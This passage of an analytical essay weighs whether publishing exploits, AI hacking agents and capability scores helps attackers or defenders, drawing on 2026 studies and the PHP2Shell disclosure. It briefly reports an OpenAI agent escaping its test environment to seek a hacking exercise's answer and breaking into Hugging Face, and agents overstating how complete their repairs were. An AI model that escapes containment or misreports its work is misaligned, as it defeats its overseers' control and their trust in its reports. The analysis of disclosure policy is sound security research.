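Several interviewees had abandoned ideas they could find no ethical way to pursue. One had wanted to replicate sophisticated attacks but could not see how to do so on a university network. Abandoned ideas don't appear in an audit of published papers, so researchers may be more careful than the 15% figure suggests. Studies of academic papers also cover only part of the field. One industry researcher thought academics were "overly cautious" and companies "dramatically under-cautious".

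### Positions on what to publish

A few researchers have published their positions, and they disagree partly because they are discussing different things. Douglas McKee of Rapid7, which maintains Metasploit, writes about proof-of-concept code for particular flaws in SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*. McKee argues that well-funded attackers will write their own exploits anyway, and that defenders who have never seen an exploit cannot test whether their systems would detect it. McKee adds that AI helps defenders too, because they can now turn a published proof of concept into detection rules within seconds.

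McKee's own opening example shows that rules written in seconds protect only the organisations that install them in time. In December 2025, attackers used a public proof of concept for React2Shell, a flaw in a widely used web framework, to target more than 50 organisations within hours. McKee concedes that unskilled attackers benefit from published code and asks researchers to "disclose with discipline", but does not say what they should hold back.

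IBM's Fussell is more concerned with techniques, and would share them among professionals while being careful about "how loudly we publish". Fussell already sees conference speakers leaving out their full code and toolmakers limiting early versions to people they know. Basic material would stay public, but newcomers would find it harder to learn advanced work, and companies that build detections from public research would need private partners. Fussell accepts these drawbacks because techniques stay useful for longer when they are kept out of training data. Well-connected defenders would gain the most from this arrangement, and they are probably not the ones who most need help.

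In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should build stronger attack agents but keep them in controlled environments. They think AI attacks are inevitable, because an attacker can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model and can profit even if most attempts fail. In their view, defenders therefore need equally capable agents to anticipate those attacks. They propose that developers test each version's attack skills and use the results to decide where it may run. The agents would work only in audited cyber ranges, which are isolated copies of real networks where every action is logged. Developers would use the agents' findings to train separate agents that only detect and repair flaws, and release those.

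The plan relies on containing attack agents, though Zhuo and colleagues themselves argue that restricting access to a model fails in the end because models leak or other people rebuild them. An attack agent could also leak or be rebuilt. Isolation has also failed in practice. According to Happe and colleagues, the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face had escaped its test environment to look for the answer to a hacking exercise. A cyber range can still reduce the risk, but the people running it need to plan for escapes.

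Happe, Cito and Wachter lean towards restricting access to capable models and tools until defenders are better prepared or reliable technical controls exist. They generally favour open-weight models, because defenders can use and inspect them, but make an exception for models with offensive skills. They think providers should keep those models' weights private and check who their customers are. They also want researchers who build agents to publish a safety review of what the agent will refuse to do and what it can't be relied on to refuse, and conferences to ask whether a release could be reversed. They give no test for when defenders would be ready, so the restrictions could last a very long time. Happe and Cito have been more open in practice, since their audit lists their own agent, Cochise, as a full public release.

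Someone could publish a proof of concept for a patched flaw, discuss a new technique in private and keep an attack agent on a closed network while agreeing with much of all four positions. The deeper disagreement is over how much delaying attackers helps defenders. McKee and Zhuo et al. expect capable attackers to get what they need regardless, so they think secrecy mainly leaves defenders less prepared. Fussell and Happe et al. think slowing attackers down, even temporarily, gives defenders time they can use.

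## Evidence on whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Slowing attackers helps only if the delay is long enough for defenders to use. Theory identifies factors to check, and experiments and incidents from 2026 provide measurements of some of them. Nearly all of these measurements concern the details of specific flaws, not agents or scores.

### What the theory predicts

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked when publishing research makes its misuse more or less likely. When OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, a text generator, in 2019, both the company and its critics borrowed their arguments from computer security. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that those arguments applied to AI research.

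Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publishing does little harm if attackers would soon have found the knowledge themselves or can't use it. The attackers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe ask the same questions about defenders, and also whether a good fix exists and how fast it can reach everyone who needs it. They don't accept the common excuse that another group will publish soon anyway. Every group could say that, so researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

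Publishing a software flaw tends to help defenders, because somebody else can probably find the flaw, a patch removes it completely, and automatic updates deliver the patch. Shevlane and Dafoe expected openness to help defenders less in AI, mainly because misuse of AI often exploits people. For example, criminals had recently used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This exploited the fact that people recognise each other by voice, which no update can change. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make security worse "in a significant fraction of cases".

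That reason mostly doesn't apply to an agent that attacks software, since vendors can patch each flaw it uses. But the agent itself can't be patched, so it falls between the two cases Shevlane and Dafoe considered.

A published score gives attackers little they can use, and if the model is publicly available, they can test it themselves. Defenders get a warning, but Shevlane and Dafoe point out that it is redundant when everyone already knows about the danger. The first credible report that a model can break into a company's network may change security budgets, but the tenth probably won't. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework therefore predicts that publishing a score has little effect on either side.

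A released agent mostly helps people who can run it but couldn't have built it. The size of that group depends on the agent. Many programmers could have written the Illinois group's 91-line agent, but far fewer could have built the systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. Defenders benefit if they can run the agent and fix what it finds before attackers use it. Judging which effect is larger requires knowing how fast attackers work and how well defenders' repairs hold up.

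### How quickly a patch becomes an exploit

Attackers work out a flaw from its patch by comparing the software before and after the fix. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how quickly Anthropic's models could do this with 18 security fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages. The models got the code change, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix, but no internet access. An exploit counted only if it read a protected file on the old version but not on the new one.

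Mythos Preview built exploits for 8 of the 18 flaws. The first exploit took just under an hour, and the whole set took about 12 hours. Mozilla had published the fix for that first flaw 18 days before it released a version of Firefox with the fix.

Windows is harder because Microsoft doesn't publish its source code, so the models had to work from the compiled programs. Mythos Preview still turned 8 of 21 patches into full exploits that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. This cost $15,700, or about $2,000 per exploit. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and the model triggered 13 of them.

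Users are exposed for the length of the patch gap minus the time an attacker needs to build an exploit, so faster exploit development means longer exposure. If the exploit takes longer to build than the gap lasts, users are not exposed.

| Patch gap | Time to build an exploit | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 18 days | 30 days | None |
| 18 days | 1 hour | 17 days 23 hours |
| 7 days | 1 hour | 6 days 23 hours |

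Attackers used to normally take about 30 days to exploit a flaw. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, cited by Xiao and colleagues, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. Mozilla has since moved its small updates from monthly to roughly weekly, and the last two rows reflect this change.

Publishing an exploit on the day of the patch cuts the attacker's building time to zero, and the same subtraction gives the added exposure. If the patch gap is 60 days and the exploit would have taken 30 days to build, publishing it doubles the exposure from 30 days to 60. If a model could have built it in an hour, publishing it adds an hour. The case for withholding exploits for patched flaws therefore gets weaker as models improve, but only against attackers who have the best models. Claude Opus 4.8, which was publicly available, built only two of the Firefox exploits even with its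 safeguards off. A published exploit would still have saved an attacker limited to that model a lot of work on most of these flaws.

The test makes attacks look easier than they are. It ran only the JavaScript engine, whereas someone attacking a Firefox user would also have to escape the sandbox that confines it. The times are the fastest of three attempts, and ten of the Firefox patches yielded no exploit. The Windows exploits work only for someone who can already run programs on the machine. Attackers also need time to find victims and avoid detection. However, the 18 days cover only the time until Firefox's release, and users take longer still to install it. Anthropic sells the models it was testing, and few outsiders could have repeated the work because it had restricted access to the strongest one.

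### Whether repairs hold

Faster patching helps only if the patches work. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), Heldt, Turk and colleagues had AI agents attack and repair the same software in five test environments. The flaws had no public write-ups or fixes, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Some were real, still unpatched flaws that the researchers had reported privately.

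Across seven AI systems, agents scored better at repair in two environments and at attack in three. The researchers also tested three systems on 209 publicly known memory flaws. GPT-5.5 succeeded at 201 attacks and 178 repairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 at 167 attacks and 120 repairs. The older GPT-5.3-Codex did slightly better at repair, with 175 repairs and 161 attacks, though that difference could be chance. GPT-5.5 succeeded at 40 more attacks than GPT-5.3-Codex but only three more repairs.

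The "subsequent attacks" in the paper's subtitle were carried out by AI agents in a laboratory. In one experiment, an attacking agent could read the defender's repair before trying to beat it, and it won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. This result is less decisive than it sounds because the attacker also won whenever the repair broke the program, and the researchers examined only five rounds closely. In a separate check that is easier to interpret, another exploit still worked in 92 of 524 tests (18%) after a defender had stopped the original one, although some of those tests were run on half-finished repairs. Agents also overrated their own work on the nonpublic flaws, where 9 of the 12 repairs they had called complete earned less than full marks.

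These results suggest that defenders can't rely on an AI to fix a published flaw. They don't measure the effect of publication, because the study didn't compare publishing a flaw with keeping it secret. The closest evidence is a small experiment in which GPT-6 Sol was told in some runs where in the code to look. With these hints, one of nine repairs improved and the rest didn't change. Of seven attacks, one improved, two got worse and four didn't change. If anything, this favours telling defenders where a flaw is, but it doesn't support telling everyone, because a maintainer can get the same hint from a private report.

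### Attacks that begin with a clue

Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge, maintains an open-source library for building web servers. In August 2026 he received a private report of a flaw that could let visitors read files they shouldn't. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) describes two separate events that later discussion has tended to merge.

Before writing a fix, he asked an AI agent to look for that general kind of problem in the affected code. Claude Fable refused, but DeepSeek V4 Pro found several related flaws, and his agent wrote an exploit for a test server in under a minute. The "rumour" in the title is what he knew about the problem when he started the search. This was very useful information because it included which code to search.

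He then posted his fix publicly so that others could review it. Within about ten minutes, his website was receiving requests that tried the same kind of attack, and he concluded that automated systems were watching public code for fixes. Whoever sent the requests could see the fix, so they didn't need a rumour. Bots send requests like these to websites all the time, and he gives no count from before the fix, so the timing suggests but doesn't prove that the fix prompted them.

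Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, thought this speed looked incompatible with the way open-source projects keep flaws secret. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, went further and wrote that "a mere rumor" is enough for an agent. That claim is too broad to rest on one maintainer's test of his own library. Still, others are looking for the same kind of clue. Jacob, who had reported a flaw in the OpenStack cloud software, describes on the oss-sec mailing list using language models to search bug reports, commit comments and code reviews for security details that engineers had accidentally revealed.

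PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in the PHP language, was a much larger test of secrecy in October 2026, since PHP runs around 70% of websites. The worry about rediscovery was justified, because the security firm Calif had found one of the flaws in August with GPT-5.6 Sol, and another firm, Wiz, independently found both. The companies involved tried to keep the flaws secret until a patch was ready, and Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, says they "almost pulled it off".

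*PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) describes three leaks in the last two days before the official patch came out on 21 October. The flaws' CVE numbers appeared on forums, Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit working, and the software supplier Chainguard released copies of PHP that already contained the fix.

OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that a telltale element of the attack did not appear on the firm's decoy servers in the six weeks before 20 October. It first appeared about two hours after the patch. Some suspicious requests arrived about 16 hours before the patch, but OffSeq is less sure that they were aimed at these flaws. The firm saw only nine addresses in all, and its decoys can't show whether an attack would have worked.

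From these counts, the leaks and the patch appear to have set off the attacks, but *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that other sensors recorded attempts as early as 17 October, three days before the first leak Pearlman describes. Someone may have learned of the flaws from the people preparing the fix, or found them independently, as Wiz did. Mass activity began only after the patch. A week later, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that hackers linked to China had used the flaws and that 24 firewalls had been compromised. It isn't clear which clue, if any, those hackers relied on.

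When attacks start before the patch, users are exposed for longer than the patch gap, in this case by up to four days. Such early attacks may now be common. Madhavapeddy cites figures from Google, which owns Mandiant, that put the average time from patch to exploitation at minus seven days, compared with about 63 days in 2018–19. Attackers who exploited a flaw before its patch was released can't have learned of it from the patch. However, the average covers only flaws that somebody exploited, and a few that attackers had used secretly for months could lower it considerably.

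Published exploit code may also speed up attacks less than it once did. Attackers used public code for React2Shell, the web framework flaw in McKee's example, within hours. But they also tried to exploit a flaw in the programming notebook marimo nine hours after its announcement, when no public proof of concept existed. The comparison is crude because the flaws are different, and it doesn't measure how many people attacked. Published code probably matters most to attackers who couldn't have written their own.

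### Changing the embargo

OpenAI drew on the PHP response for a disclosure plan that it published on the day of the patch, in OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, sets out its five stages:

1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw and build a fix, then use AI models to look for ways around it.
2. Organisations that need time to prepare, such as hosting companies, get early notice.
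3. Governments join the response.
4. Once the plans are settled, maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
5. After the patch ships, everyone involved publishes guidance and helps users install it.

Maintainers have the final say over who is told early, and each participant gets only the details its job requires. According to the plan, "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability", and the timetable can change if a flaw leaks. Each additional organisation told early can protect its customers sooner, but also increases the risk of a leak. OpenAI has asked maintainers and operators how to weigh the two. The PHP case doesn't settle the question, because although early notice let companies such as Cloudflare prepare protections, nobody knows how many attacks those protections stopped.

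This plan is for flaws that affect many products at once, and most open-source projects will never have a coalition supporting them. Willison quotes Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, which received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and then more than 40 in a single month. About three-quarters contained something worth examining, so he couldn't ignore them. For a project like that, the length of the embargo matters less than having someone to write the patches.

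### Released agents and published scores

There is much less evidence on released agents. Criminals took up Mimikatz and cracked copies of Cobalt Strike, and they have many AI tools to try, since 21 of the papers in Happe and Cito's audit published code. But no released research agent appears as the attackers' tool in the accounts of the attacks above. Criminals' use of Mimikatz makes it likely that they would use such agents too, though it doesn't show how much harm this would add.

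Defenders' gains from AI are easier to find, but few of them depended on releasing an agent. Google kept Big Sleep private while it found flaws, and the AI Cyber Challenge systems found 18 real flaws before DARPA had the systems released. There is a stronger case for releasing open-weight models than for releasing agents, because Madhavapeddy and the Hugging Face staff investigating a break-in at the company each turned to an open-weight model after Claude refused.

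None of these studies isolates the effect of publishing a score or shows that a score led attackers to seek the capability. A score could at least help attackers choose a model. Heldt and colleagues found that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 averaged 0.59 out of 1 on attacks, about the same as Claude Opus 5 and far above GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.13. An attacker could learn much the same by trying all three models.

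The effect of publishing capability results on attacks would be difficult to measure. OffSeq could look for attacks on PHP because they contained a distinctive feature that its decoys had not recorded before. An attacker who reads about a model's success rate and decides to try the model leaves no such sign. Companies also tend to publish scores when they release a new model, so a later rise in attacks could come from the model itself rather than the scores.
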